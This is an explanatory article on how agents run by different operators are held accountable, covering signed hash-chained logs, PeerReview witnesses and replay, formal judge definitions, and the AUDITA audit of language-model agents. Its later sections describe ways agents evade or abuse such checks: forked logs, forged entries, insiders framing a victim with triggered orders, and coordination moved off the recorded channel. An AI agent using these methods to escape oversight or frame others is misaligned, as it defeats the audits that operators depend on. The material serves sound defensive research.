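# Accountability among autonomous agents through publicly provable violations and community enforcement

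## What it means to prove a violation in public

Accountability among autonomous agents is the study of how programs that belong to different people can hold one another to agreed rules. An agent is a program that acts on its own within some task, such as buying parts or booking freight. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and can change or stop it. An operator that runs every agent can read all the records and switch off any agent that misbehaves. When agents have different operators, no one has this power over all of them. The victim of a broken rule then has to convince others, who have no reason to take the victim's word, and they have to decide whether to act. Community enforcement is punishment by members of the community who were not the victims, for instance by refusing to deal with the offender. Computer scientists have worked on the problem for about two decades,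 at first for networks of servers, and designers of AI agents now borrow their methods.

Suppose a workshop's trading agent and a wholesaler's agent agree on a price for a machine part, and the workshop's agent pays. The wholesaler's agent then sells the same part to somebody else for more. When the workshop complains, the wholesaler denies having sold it the part and opens its log, which has no record of the sale. But the log is stored on the wholesaler's own computers, and its staff could have edited it. The workshop has a log too, but an outsider has no better reason to believe that one.

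*Practical accountability for distributed systems* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel) describes systems in which each administrator can observe and control only the machines in her own domain. The administrators may be business competitors who would rather not share information. *Distributed Security* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of a supply chain, where manufacturers, carriers, retailers and banks must keep accurate records together although none of them fully trusts the others.

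Accountability tries to identify a party after it breaks the rule, so that the prospect of a penalty deters violations. This is a weaker aim than making cheating impossible, for example by routing every sale through an exchange that releases each part once. Graf, Küsters and Rausch (2022) point out in *AUC* that the weaker aim can often be met with simpler components and may require fewer assumptions about who is honest. Accountability depends on publicly verifiable evidence, meaning data that lets any outsider confirm a violation without trusting the accuser.

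### Hashes, signatures and logs

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash under the functions in current use. Someone who keeps the 32-byte hash of a gigabyte of records can therefore check years later whether the records have changed.

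A digital signature ties a message to a key. The operator generates two matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. The agent signs a message with the secret key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits exactly that message. A password shared between buyer and seller would not prove to a stranger that the seller sent a message, because the buyer could have used the password to fabricate the message.

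A tamper-evident log combines the two. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If m₁, m₂, m₃ and so on are the recorded messages and H is the hash function, then

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, mₖ).

Each log entry is linked to the previous one by a hash, so changing an entry changes every hash from that point on, and the latest hash fixes the whole history. *Threshold Logical Clocks for Asynchronous Distributed Coordination and Consensus* (2019) treats it as standard practice for each node, or machine, in a network to sign every entry together with its link to the previous one. If a signed entry records an action that the protocol forbids at that point, the entry is itself evidence of the violation. Correct nodes pass it along until all of them have it and can exclude the offender.

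The links alone would not have protected the workshop, because the wholesaler owns its log and can delete the sale and quickly recompute every later hash. Someone outside also needs to hold an earlier signed hash. Suppose the workshop's agent received the signed h₄₀ along with its receipt. If the wholesaler later signs and presents a log with a different fortieth hash, it has signed two conflicting histories. *Authenticated Append-only Skip Lists* presents a data structure for very long logs that relies on the same step. Whoever maintains the log commits to a digest of it, and others check later proofs against that digest.

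For AI agents, the entries need more information. A program that makes random choices can give different answers to the same input, so an auditor who wants to repeat a step also needs those choices. *AUDITA* (2026), a design for auditing such agents, therefore records a random seed and a hash of the model. It also mentions a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, for hash-chained audit records of agents in which the signature is optional. Without a signature, an outsider can check that a chain is intact but cannot attribute it to anyone.

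### One item, two buyers

A seller's agent S signs "item 7 is sold to A" and sends the statement to buyer A. An hour later it signs "item 7 is sold to B" and sends that to buyer B. Under the market's rules, every item has its own number, and a sale is final unless the buyer signs a release. Neither statement shows a violation on its own.

Together, the two signed statements prove that S broke the rules. An outsider can confirm this with only S's public key and the rules of the market. She checks both signatures and sees that the statements contradict each other. She doesn't need to know which came first, whether A is honest, or what S's log contains. Signing contradictory statements, usually to show different ones to different parties, is called equivocation. The rewritten log above is another example, since the wholesaler signed two versions of entry 40. Ethereum, a public blockchain, applies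 the same logic when it automatically fines participants for contradictory votes.

S's only defence is to produce A's signed release. If the rules didn't mention releases, S could claim that A cancelled by telephone, and the outsider would again have to weigh one party's word against the other's. Much of the proof's strength therefore comes from how the rule is written.

The proof also doesn't establish motive. S may have meant to cheat, or its operator may have restored an old backup in which item 7 was still for sale. Künnemann, Garg and Backes, in *Accountability in the Decentralised-Adversary Setting*, distinguish accountability in this sense from legal blame, which also requires intent and foreseeability. In practice, someone also has to compare the two receipts. As long as A and B show theirs to nobody, each holds half of a proof without knowing it.

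### What signatures cannot settle

Suppose A pays and never gets a receipt. A has no message to show as proof, and S can answer that it sent the receipt and the network lost it, or that A is hiding it to get a refund. The same problem arises in elections, and *Dispute Resolution in Voting* (2020) reviews how earlier definitions handled it. Under one, when a voter claims that the authorities recorded her ballot wrongly, the judge may name several parties without deciding which of them is at fault. Another avoids this ambiguity by ignoring voters who say they never received a confirmation. Neither is attractive, because an ambiguous verdict gives no particular party a reason to fear punishment, and ignoring complaints leaves honest victims without help.

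The victim knows what happened. Graf and colleagues account for this with two kinds of judge. A public judge uses only data everyone can see. A local judge belongs to one participant and can also use that participant's private knowledge, so Alice can tell that the ballot she submitted is missing from the public board. But she might be lying, so strangers have little reason to trust her verdict. In the market, A can sensibly stop trading with S but has no proof to show others when asking them to do the same.

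Agents can also act without leaving a record. Two sellers' agents, for example, might fix prices over a private channel. Künnemann and colleagues call it "hopelessly unrealistic" to assume that anyone can monitor all communication; a web server cannot be sure that two of its clients are not talking to each other elsewhere. The manual for Tamarin Prover, software for checking security protocols, therefore requires a protocol to ensure that deviating parties leave publicly observable evidence.

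S can also lie about the physical world, for example by signing "item 7 has run for 200 hours" when the true figure is 2,000. The signature proves that S made the claim, but to prove the claim false, somebody has to inspect the machine or trust a sensor whose readings are open to the same doubt.

Stolen keys pose a different problem, because the evidence looks flawless. If a thief copied S's secret key and signed the second sale, A and B hold exactly the same receipts as if S had signed it. Formal models often settle the matter by definition. In the verification method that Künnemann and colleagues set out to justify, a party that exposes its secrets counts as corrupted. Markets can adopt the same rule as a form of strict liability, under which an operator is responsible for whatever its key signs. This is hard on a careful operator who suffers a break-in, but without the rule any seller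 caught by two receipts could claim that its key was stolen.

### Completeness, accuracy and the judge

Two properties describe how well a design works within its limits. Completeness means that violations of the covered kind eventually come to light. Accuracy means that no party that kept the rules is ever convicted. A design can easily achieve completeness alone by convicting everyone, or accuracy alone by convicting no one. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system of signed logs and witnesses for exposing faulty machines that aims for both. The system is designed to ensure that a fault whose effects reach a correct machine will eventually count against a faulty one, and that a correct machine can always defend itself.

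In *Auditable Register Emulations* (2019), which concerns data spread over several storage machines, completeness protects the system from readers who fetch data unnoticed, while accuracy protects honest readers from faulty machines that would make them appear guilty. An auditor needs records from a threshold number of machines before it has evidence of a read, so faulty machines cannot frame a reader on their own as long as there are fewer of them than the threshold.

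*Accountability* (Küsters, Truderung and Vogt, 2010) gives the most influential formal account, with a definition meant to cover contract signing, auctions and elections. *Cryptographic Security Analysis of E-voting Systems* (Küsters and Müller, 2017) restates it. A protocol assigns each party a program to follow, and a run is one complete execution of the protocol. A judge examines the run and issues a verdict built from statements of the form dis(a), "party a did not follow its program", joined by "and" (∧) and "or" (∨). The judge can be a procedure rather than a person or an office. When its inputs are public, anyone can carry it out, and in this sense a proof can be public.

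The designer then writes down who must answer for what, in constraints of the form

α ⇒ ψ₁ | ψ₂ | … | ψₖ.

Here α is a set of runs in which something went wrong, and each ψ is a minimal acceptable verdict. For every run in α, the judge's verdict must logically imply at least one of the ψs. The judge must also be fair, meaning that it states a false verdict with at most negligible probability. Fairness is the formal version of accuracy, and meeting the constraints corresponds to completeness.

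For the double sale, let α contain the runs in which two honest buyers hold signed receipts for item 7 and neither has released it. The constraint is α ⇒ dis(S), and the judge runs the outsider's check of the two signatures. For the missing receipt, the best fair verdict is dis(S) ∨ dis(A). Küsters and Müller consider such verdicts too weak in practice and ask for individual accountability, where the judge can single out at least one offender. Their electoral example is a wrong result for which the judge can only say that some voter, or the bulletin board, or all the trustees misbehaved, so nobody faces consequences.

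The definition also allows a tolerance, δ. Whatever the adversary does, the judge must fail to deliver an adequate verdict with probability at most δ, plus a negligible term. In elections δ is above zero because many voters never check their ballots. In the market example, suppose each honest buyer independently posts its receipt on a public board with probability 0.8. If a seller sells an item twice, both receipts appear with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the seller escapes with probability 0.36. A seller who sells it to ten buyers escapes only if fewer than two of them post, which happens about four times in a million. Since the bound must hold whatever the seller does, δ is 0.36, the escape probability for a seller who sells the item only twice.

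The definition has proved useful. Küsters and colleagues applied it to protocols for all three of their tasks, found one protocol unusable in practice, and repaired it. Its weakness is the constraints. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (2015) notes that the framework takes them as given and complete, and that its designers build a new judge for every protocol. Künnemann and colleagues illustrate the problem with a case in which A and B can each cause a violation alone, and both do. The constraint α ⇒ dis(A) | dis(B) is satisfied when the judge names only A. Demanding dis(A) ∧ dis(B) is unfair whenever only one of them is guilty. The designer can split α into the runs where A misbehaves and the runs where B does, but this in effect writes the detection procedure into the standard meant to test it.

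They also prove, more generally, that no design can identify every culprit when several parties may coordinate in secret. Deviating parties can signal to each other and make one's conduct depend on the other's, so the record is consistent with more than one account of who caused the harm. Under their weaker definitions, a verdict still names only parties that deviated, and names at least one after every violation. They think this is usually enough for deterrence, but a court that divides damages among wrongdoers would need a stronger guarantee.

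### Punishing and answering

The judge only identifies violators, and Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright (2011) object in *Towards a Formal Model of Accountability* that this leaves holding them to account outside the system. They define accountability by punishment instead. A party is accountable for a rule if, whenever it breaks the rule, there is some chance that it is or could be punished, where punishment means ending up worse off than if it had complied. The definition covers penalties that an authority imposes and penalties that happen automatically, even if nobody identifies the offender or notices the offence. Their example of an automatic penalty is the second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the rule is to bid what the item is worth to you, overbidding risks buying at a loss and underbidding risks missing a bargain.

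This gain in generality helps little with community enforcement, because a trader who shuns cheats has to know which traders cheated. Künnemann and colleagues make much the same reply, that any form of punishment requires knowing whom to punish.

Outside computer science, accountability more often means giving and demanding an account. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) draws on Lindberg's definition from the social sciences, in which one party owes another an account of its conduct in some domain, and the other may demand information and reasons and may punish a refusal to supply them. This punishment is separate from any punishment for the deed itself, which partly solves the problem of the missing receipt. If the rules oblige S to answer complaints on a public board within a day, everyone can see when S fails to answer, though they still cannot tell who was right about the receipt.

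Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, want software agents to take part in such exchanges, including agents controlled by different organisations. They follow a three-phase scheme in which one side reports, the two sides debate, and the side that asked for the report passes judgment. In their fictional earthquake example, a supply robot arrives hours late because it met an obstacle missing from its map. When asked why it had not requested a new aerial survey, the robot cites a rule that allows this only when the map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The human in charge lowers the threshold to one hour and sends a drone with the supplies.

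The inquiry fixed a bad rule even though no party had broken one, so the judge described by Küsters, Truderung and Vogt would have had nothing to report. Such an inquiry requires a more detailed record, because an agent must store what it knew at each decision, which options it considered and why it chose as it did. Cranefield and Oren concede that nobody can say in general when such a record is complete enough. The scenario also relies on someone with the power to rewrite the rule for every robot, which nobody has among rival traders.

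### Four questions for any design

Designs for public accountability differ along four lines, and the market of S, A and B is enough to show each of them.

- **What can be proven?** Two receipts prove a double sale to anyone. A missing receipt, a private deal or a false meter reading needs some further source of evidence, or goes unpunished.
- **Who punishes?** Code may take the seller's money automatically, other traders may each decide to stay away, or some body may strike the seller off a list. A valid proof obliges none of the people involved to act on it.
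- **Who is protected, and how?** S needs protection from framing and a chance to show a signed release. A and B may need protection from S, since posting a receipt tells the whole market who complained.
- **What does the design assume about governance?** Somebody wrote the rule that a sale is final, somebody admits new traders, and somebody keeps the directory that says which public key belongs to S. Whoever keeps that directory could list a new key under S's name, sign two receipts with it, and convict S of a sale it never made.

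## PeerReview: signed logs and witnesses that expose faulty machines

The two receipts for item 7 contradict each other, so anyone who holds both can see that the seller broke the rules. Many violations are harder to spot, because a message can look ordinary and be wrong only given what its sender received or promised earlier. PeerReview (Haeberlen et al., 2007) also handles these cases. Every machine keeps a signed log of its messages, and other machines rerun its program on the logged inputs to check that it sent what it should have.

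A toy protocol from their paper shows the difficulty. A server has 10 units of storage to lend. It should grant a request only if enough units are free, and clients release their units when they finish. Suppose the server grants 5 units to client X, then grants 8 to client Y while X is still using its 5. Each client got the storage it asked for, and only someone who sees both grants can tell that the server has promised 13 units.

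PeerReview calls the server and each of its clients a node. A node is honest if it runs the agreed program and faulty if it deviates from it, whether through fraud, a break-in or a bug.

### How a node commits to its log

Each node logs every message it sends or receives, in order, along with occasional snapshots of its program's state. Entry k has a sequence number sₖ, a type tₖ (such as SEND or RECV) and content cₖ. Its hash is

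hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ sₖ ‖ tₖ ‖ H(cₖ)),

where ‖ means joining strings end to end. As in any hash-linked log, hₖ fixes the whole history up to entry k. The node signs the pair (sₖ, hₖ), and this signed pair, the authenticator, commits it to that history.

Every message carries an authenticator. When the server grants X its 5 units, it logs the grant, then sends it with hₖ₋₁ and the authenticator. X recomputes hₖ from these and discards the message if the signature doesn't match. Otherwise X logs the message and returns an acknowledgement with an authenticator from its own log. X can then prove that the server logged the grant, and the server can prove that X logged its arrival. Neither can invent messages from the other, because the log entry for a received message must contain the sender's authenticator.

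### Witnesses, forked logs and replay

Every node has a set of witnesses, which are other nodes that check it. Companies that jointly run a network might witness their partners' nodes, and clients might witness the servers they depend on. In an open peer-to-peer network, the witnesses can be the nodes whose identifiers are closest to the node's own. Nodes must not choose their own identifiers there, because a dishonest node could pick one that gives it colluding nodes as witnesses.

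The overcommitted server could try to avoid detection by keeping two logs, one with only its dealings with X and one with only its dealings with Y. Each would look correct. But X and Y forward the authenticators they receive to the server's witnesses. Each witness periodically picks the authenticators with the lowest and highest sequence numbers and demands every entry in between. An honest node can always answer with a single chain that passes through every hash it has signed, but if the server has forked its log, any chain that contains the hash it gave X will lack the one it gave Y, which gives the witness proof of equivocation.

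The witness also searches the server's log for authenticators from other nodes and passes them to those nodes' witnesses. Without this step, a faulty server could help conceal another node's faults by withholding that node's authenticators.

If the server records both grants in one log, the witness detects the violation during the audit. The witness starts a reference copy of the program the server is supposed to run, loads a recent snapshot, feeds in the logged inputs and compares the outputs with the logged ones. The reference copy has 5 units left, so it would not grant 8. The log segment and the matching authenticator are evidence that any other node can check by repeating the replay.

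Designers don't have to write out the rules separately, because replay uses the program itself as the definition of correct behaviour. But this means that replay can't detect abuses the program allows. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a shared storage system that lets users declare how much space they will contribute. If the program accepts zero, a freeloader who declares zero passes every audit.

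### Trusted, suspected or exposed

Each node marks every other node it deals with as exposed, suspected or trusted. It marks a node as exposed when it holds proof of misbehaviour, and this verdict is permanent. It suspects a node that has failed to acknowledge a message or hand over part of its log, and otherwise trusts it.

Other nodes only suspect a silent node, because honest nodes can be silent too. The network may have lost the message, or the node may be slow or temporarily offline, and other nodes can't tell these cases from a refusal. PeerReview therefore gives the silent node a way to clear itself. If X sends the server a message and gets no reply, X passes the message to the server's witnesses as a challenge, and they forward it. The server can then accept and acknowledge the message, or resend its old acknowledgement if it had already received the original. A challenge for missing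 log entries consists of two of the node's authenticators, and an honest node answers with the log segment that connects them.

Honest nodes can stop dealing with a suspect until it answers every open challenge, and then trust it again. A malicious accuser gains little, since an honest node can clear itself by replying. A faulty node must either comply or remain cut off. In the market, a challenge would serve the same purpose as the public complaints board, since a seller that never acknowledged a payment would stay under suspicion.

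Nodes that were not involved also need the evidence, so each node periodically asks its partners' witnesses for any challenges and proofs they have collected. It checks these itself, so it doesn't have to trust the witnesses, and honest nodes eventually agree. PeerReview leaves further punishment, such as ejecting an exposed node from the network, to the application.

### The guarantees and their conditions

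The completeness guarantee has two parts. If a node never acknowledges a message from an honest node, every honest node eventually and permanently suspects it. If a node breaks the protocol in a way that affects an honest node, every honest node eventually exposes, or permanently suspects, either that node or a faulty accomplice that passed on the effects. Honest nodes may therefore catch only the accomplice, not the node that first broke the protocol.

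Accuracy means that no honest node ever exposes another honest node, or suspects it forever. Temporary suspicion remains possible.

These guarantees rest on several conditions:

- Given the same inputs, the program always produces the same outputs.
- Messages between honest nodes eventually arrive if the sender keeps trying.
- Nobody can forge signatures or find two inputs with the same hash.
- Each node has a key tied to a unique identity.
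- Witnesses can obtain the reference program for the nodes they check.
- Every faulty node has at least one honest witness.

Only completeness depends on the honest witness. If all of a faulty node's witnesses are corrupt, they can ignore its violations. They still cannot frame an honest node, because others would check their evidence and reject it.

The identity condition requires some governance, because somebody has to issue the certificates that tie keys to nodes and refuse a new certificate to an operator whose node has been exposed. Nasrulin, Chotkan and Pouwelse (2023), in *Sustainable Cooperation in Peer-To-Peer Networks*, point out that offenders in open networks can trivially return under a new name. A permanent verdict of "exposed" therefore has little effect on them.

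### Tests and costs

Haeberlen and colleagues applied PeerReview to a network file system, a peer-to-peer email service called ePOST, and a video-streaming system in which viewers forward the stream to one another. In one ePOST test, three colluding nodes held all the main copies of an object and claimed it did not exist. They could have continued this deception indefinitely without PeerReview, but it exposed them after their first false answer, and ePOST restored the copies from its archive.

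The streaming test had 100 viewers, each with two witnesses, and one viewer tried to avoid forwarding data. When it forwarded data only after a challenge, it still received most of the stream on time but had to send more traffic than if it had cooperated. When it refused altogether, the others stopped sending to it.

PeerReview added considerable overhead. A trivial request to the file server took 1.6 milliseconds on average instead of 0.08, mostly because of the signatures. This delay matters in a local network but hardly at all over the internet. With two witnesses per server, throughput fell to about a third, since each server also had to replay the work of two others. Servers could recover almost all of the lost throughput during short bursts by postponing audits until quieter periods. In ePOST, five witnesses per node raised average traffic from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second, and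 each node's log grew by 14.4 megabytes an hour, or about 125 gigabytes a year.

Traffic for the fork check grows with the square of the number of witnesses per node, which limits the size of the network. If up to a tenth of the nodes may be faulty, guaranteeing detection requires each node to have a tenth of all nodes as witnesses. The researchers estimated that a typical home connection at the time could support 13 witnesses per node, and so a network of about 130 nodes.

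PeerReview can scale much further if a tiny risk of missing a fault is acceptable. If witnesses are chosen at random and a tenth of all nodes are faulty, the chance that all ten of a node's witnesses are faulty is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Across a network of 10,000 nodes, the chance that any node has only faulty witnesses is then about one in a million. With small witness sets and random sampling of the authenticators that nodes forward, the estimated size limit for ePOST rose to more than 10,000 nodes.

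Witnesses must also be willing to do this work. In *FullReview*, Diarra, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2014) regarded PeerReview as vulnerable to selfish nodes and proposed a different protocol for networks that contain them. Competing businesses would face the same problem, since each would rather someone else paid for the audits.

*LØ* (Nasrulin, Decouchant and colleagues, 2023) uses PeerReview's distinction between suspicion and exposure to catch blockchain miners who censor, insert or reorder transactions for profit. Its protocol checks only a few rules. In a network of 10,000 nodes handling 20 transactions a second, it needs at most 10 megabytes of extra storage. *TNIC* (Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds PeerReview and three other systems around a trusted network card. The card numbers and authenticates each outgoing message, which prevents a node from sending conflicting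 messages, but everyone must trust the card's manufacturer.

### Replaying random choices

Replay works only if the program does the same thing both times, but many programs make random choices. Computers usually produce random numbers with a procedure that turns a short starting value, called the seed, into a long sequence. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so PeerReview includes the seed in the snapshot to let a witness reproduce every random choice.

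Unfortunately, the seed also reveals every future choice. A storage server might bill its clients by periodically picking a file at random and charging the owner. Clients want to audit the server, since it could otherwise charge whomever it liked. But a client that learns the seed can predict when its file will be picked and remove it just beforehand. Choosing a new seed after each audit doesn't solve the problem, because a dishonest server could try seeds until it found one that favoured it.

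In 2009 Backes, Druschel and colleagues found a way round this in *CSAR*, an extension of PeerReview. It lets a node prove that its past random numbers were correct without revealing the next ones. The method uses a function f that anyone can compute but only the node can reverse, because only the node has the secret key. In simplified form, the node starts from a public seed s₀ and computes

sᵢ = f⁻¹(sᵢ₋₁) and rᵢ = H(sᵢ).

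The node uses rᵢ as its i-th random number and records both sᵢ and rᵢ in its log. An auditor checks that f(sᵢ) = sᵢ₋₁ and that the hash of sᵢ is rᵢ. Exactly one value of sᵢ passes, so the node cannot choose the number. Nobody else can compute sᵢ₊₁ until the node reveals it.

The node and its witnesses choose the seed together. Each first commits to a secret random value by sending its hash, and they reveal the values only after everyone has committed. The seed combines all the values, so one honest participant is enough to make it random.

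The method adds little overhead. When Backes and colleagues tested it with a 1024-bit key and computed the numbers in blocks of 100, each number took an average of 19 microseconds to generate and 6.1 to check. They also built the billing server and ran it for a simulated hour with five clients. The method increased the server's log from 56.5 to 56.7 megabytes and the data sent to the auditors from 12.5 to 13.1.

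Two weaknesses remain. A node can compute its own future numbers, so a dishonest billing server could warn a favoured client before each draw. Auditors also see the node's internal state, as they do in PeerReview, which is a problem if the operator has trade secrets or customer data to protect.

### From reference programs to registered duties

Language-model agents are harder to replay. A recorded seed fixes their random choices and a hash of the model identifies which version ran, but the output can still change because a server processing several requests at once may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding errors. *AUDITA*, published in August 2026, therefore replays requests one at a time on an otherwise idle server. If the model runs on a provider's computers and the auditor cannot fix its version and settings, exact replay is impossible, and the auditor can only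 repeat the run many times and report a statistical estimate.

PeerReview compares a node with a reference program that defines correct behaviour, but no such program exists for a language model. If a model gives a robot a dangerous order, replaying it with the same seed and inputs will produce the same order. The replay proves that the operator ran the model it declared, but it does not show whether the order was acceptable.

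*AUDITA* replaces the reference program with duties that the participants register in advance. A computer must be able to check each duty using only a participant's own signed messages, any required messages it failed to send, and the inputs it had received. For example, an agent that solves a problem must give the answer its written working leads to, and an agent that combines several answers must follow the declared rule for combining them.

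Each message names its author, cites the earlier messages it acts on, states its intended effect and carries a signature. After an accident, the auditor finds the messages whose effects contributed to the harm and reruns events with some of them removed. Suppose two agents each order a robot to speed up, and either order alone would have caused the collision. Removing one order changes nothing, while removing both prevents the collision. Each agent then gets a responsibility score of ½. In general, the score is

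1 / (|X| + |W|),

where X is a smallest set of messages whose removal prevents the harm and W is the set of messages the auditor must hold fixed during the test. If several such sets include an agent's messages, the agent gets the highest score.

The central theorem is that the audit finds a participant culpable only if the participant's own verified conduct broke a registered duty. This extends PeerReview's accuracy guarantee to cases where an attacker frames an innocent participant without forging anything. For example, the attacker can program its agent to give a dangerous order only when it sees a certain harmless message from the victim, and to cite that message in the order. The signatures are all valid, and the replay correctly shows that without the victim's message there would have been no accident. The victim was a cause of the accident, but the audit clears it because it broke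 no duty.

The theorem assumes that nobody has stolen a key. It follows almost directly from the definition of culpability, and *AUDITA* calls it "sound by careful construction". The theorem does provide real protection, but poorly designed duties would weaken it.

### How well the audit of language-model agents works

The first experiments used a team of language models (a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier) to solve school mathematics problems. The researchers introduced faults and compared each method's responsibility scores with the true ones. *AUDITA*, without access to the correct answers, had an average error of 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language model that read the log and named a culprit. The best competing method, which uses game theory to divide credit among team members, had an average error of 0.223, but it did better than *AUDITA* when the team ran on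 the smallest model tested (0.041 against 0.111).

The evaluation somewhat favours *AUDITA*, because the true scores use the same duty-based definition of responsibility as the audit. Without the duties, *AUDITA*'s error rose to 0.408, matching that of a simpler method that removes one message at a time.

A second set of experiments simulated accidents in a facility with several robots, drawing on 42 public records of real robot accidents. The audit recovered the planted responsibility exactly. Separate code computed the correct answers from the same definition that the audit used, so the perfect score mostly shows that the software works as intended. The comparison on accidents that nobody had caused is more informative. In 300 of these, the audit blamed no one, while language-model judges named a culprit every time, even though they could answer "none" under their instructions.

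The researchers also forged log entries. In all 450 trials on an unsigned copy of the log, the forgeries led the audit to blame an innocent participant, but they had no effect on the signed log. In another 600 incidents, insiders with valid keys used framing attacks like the one above. Each attack made the victim a full cause of the harm, but the audit never convicted the victim and always identified the attacker. The researchers derived these attacks from the theory, so an inventive opponent might find others.

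*AUDITA* loses its advantage when it cannot rerun events. On 184 existing logs from other systems, a reduced version picked the responsible agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for language-model judges.

The audit misses some faults even when replay is possible. Agents can influence one another outside the recorded channel. When the researchers deliberately moved 31% of the coordination there, the audit missed 15.7% of the responsibility, though it still produced no false accusations in 1,200 trials. The audit also doesn't cover harm that builds up gradually without crossing a stated limit at any particular moment. Large incidents take too long to analyse exactly, because computing time roughly doubles with each additional message that might be a cause, from about a second for 8 messages to a minute for 14.

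An agent may keep every duty, reason consistently and still reach a wrong answer that injures someone. *AUDITA* proves that no standard based on the record alone can both clear everyone who kept their duties and catch every harmful wrong answer. An auditor could do both only by solving the agent's task itself to find the right answer. The audit therefore finds such an agent involved but not culpable, as a court would find a careful driver in an unavoidable accident.

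The finding of culpability therefore depends heavily on which duties are registered. When the researchers changed only the duties and kept the facts of each incident fixed, the finding flipped in about 70% of cases. Rival operators would have to agree on these duties before anything went wrong, and each would have reason to argue for duties its own agents could easily meet.

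## Protecting the accused from framing and the accuser from exposure

Operators that register duties in advance know what the duties are, but people subject to official decisions often don't know the rule. A tax office, for example, may keep secret the income above which it checks a return, to stop taxpayers from reporting just under it. In his 2015 doctoral thesis, *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll points out that someone who suspects the process went wrong has little recourse. He designed a protocol with which such an office can prove that it applied the same secret rule to everybody. The protocol protected taxpayers against the office but gave the office no protection against taxpayers who lie.

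### Holding an authority to a secret rule

The protocol uses commitments. To commit to its rule y, the office joins it to a long random string r and publishes the hash of the two, written commit(y, r). Nobody can read the rule from the hash. Without r, an outsider could hash every plausible income limit and see which one matched. To open the commitment, the office reveals y and r, and anyone can recompute the hash. The office cannot open it to a different rule, because it would need a second input with the same hash.

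The office also needs a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him, and a friend wants to convince him that they differ without telling him which is red. The man hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or leaves them as they were, and shows them again. The friend then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, the friend could only guess, and would guess right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. Kroll's protocol uses a kind of proof that requires no such questioning. The office writes it once, as a file that anyone can check.

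Suppose the secret limit is 50,000 and a taxpayer reports an income of 62,000. The protocol runs as follows:

1. Before handling any returns, the office publishes Cy, a commitment to the limit y.
2. The taxpayer sends her return x.
3. The office computes its decision z = f(x, y), where f is the procedure that compares returns with the limit. Here z is "check this return".
4. The office makes commitments Cx and Cz to the return and the decision. In a public log that nobody can overwrite, it posts a zero-knowledge proof that the values inside Cx, Cy and Cz satisfy z = f(x, y).
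5. The office sends the taxpayer the decision and the random strings that open Cx and Cz.

The taxpayer opens the two commitments, finds her return and the decision she received, and checks that Cy is the commitment from step 1. Everyone else can check the proof without learning her income or the limit. The office would have needed a different Cy or a proof of a false statement to use a lower limit for her alone. The protocol shows that the rule is the same for everybody, but not that it is fair.

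### How a taxpayer could frame the office

Kroll's analysis was informal and considered only how to hold the office to account. *Accountability in Security Protocols* (Künnemann, Garg and Backes, 2018) found that any taxpayer could falsely accuse the office. The woman who reported 62,000 could claim that she had reported 42,000 and that the office had changed the figure. The log contains a commitment to 62,000, but the office made that commitment, so it is no better evidence than the wholesaler's own log was.

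Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes (2018), in *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols*, illustrate the problem with a toy example. A sender gives a number to a judge and to a courier, who passes it on to the judge. If the judge receives two different numbers, either the sender gave out two numbers or the courier changed one, and no procedure can determine which. If the sender must sign the number and the courier must pass on the signature, the courier can no longer change the number, so a mismatch implicates the sender.

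They repaired Kroll's protocol in the same way. The taxpayer now also commits to her return, signs the commitment, and sends the office the return with everything needed to open the commitment. The office checks that the two match, posts the commitment and her signature in the log, and signs its own reply. A taxpayer who reported 62,000 can no longer claim to have reported 42,000, because the commitment she signed opens only to 62,000. The log still hides her income from the public.

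To complain, the taxpayer hands over her return, the decision, the random string for her commitment and the office's signed reply. A journalist or an oversight body can then run the judging procedure, which first checks the log and then compares it with the complaint. If the log is in order but the complaint doesn't match what the taxpayer signed, suspicion falls on her. If the complaint matches what she signed but the office's commitments don't open to the same return and decision, suspicion falls on the office.

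The procedure blames somebody only if the decision was wrong, because untidy records are not a violation when the decision was correct. But a judge who doesn't know the secret limit cannot always tell whether it was correct. The procedure therefore needs what Künnemann and colleagues call an oracle, a source that can confirm whether z equals f(x, y). This seriously restricts public judgment, because it may depend on a truthful answer from somebody with access to the rule, such as an inspector.

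The repair also leaves taxpayers exposed. Filing a complaint reveals a taxpayer's return to whoever judges the complaint. The office can also stall by posting an invalid proof. An honest taxpayer is supposed to notice that the proof is invalid and stop, so if she complains anyway and the decision was wrong, the procedure blames both her and the office.

The researchers checked the repair with Tamarin Prover. Their software translated accountability into 27 logical statements about all possible runs of the protocol, and Tamarin proved them in just over an hour and a half. One of them rules out framing by guaranteeing that the judging procedure names a party only if the attacker controlled that party. A second repair, in which only the taxpayer commits to her return, took about half an hour to check. The researchers had found the judging procedure by trial and error, which they considered practical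 only because software could test each attempt.

The machine check covers a simplified protocol. It treats all dishonest parties as one attacker, and it leaves out the random choices that Kroll's original allowed, so its results don't apply to lotteries or random tax audits.

### Defamation-freeness

*Calling out Cheaters*, by Asharov and Orlandi, makes protection from framing part of the definition of a secure protocol. It considers two parties that compute something from their private data without showing the data to each other, such as two companies finding out which customers they share. Protocols that make cheating impossible are slow. In 2007, Aumann and Lindell had proposed covert security, a standard that takes less computation to meet, under which the honest party catches any attempt to cheat with some fixed probability ε. But a party that catches the other cheating can't convince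 anyone else, because it could have fabricated the whole exchange.

Asharov and Orlandi's version adds two procedures. Blame turns the honest party's records into a certificate, and Judgement reads a certificate and returns either the name of a cheater or "none". Whenever an honest party detects cheating, Judgement must name the cheater, except with negligible probability. The protocol must also be defamation-free, which means that for any attacker with realistic computing power,

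Pr[Judgement(Cert*) = the honest party] < μ(n).

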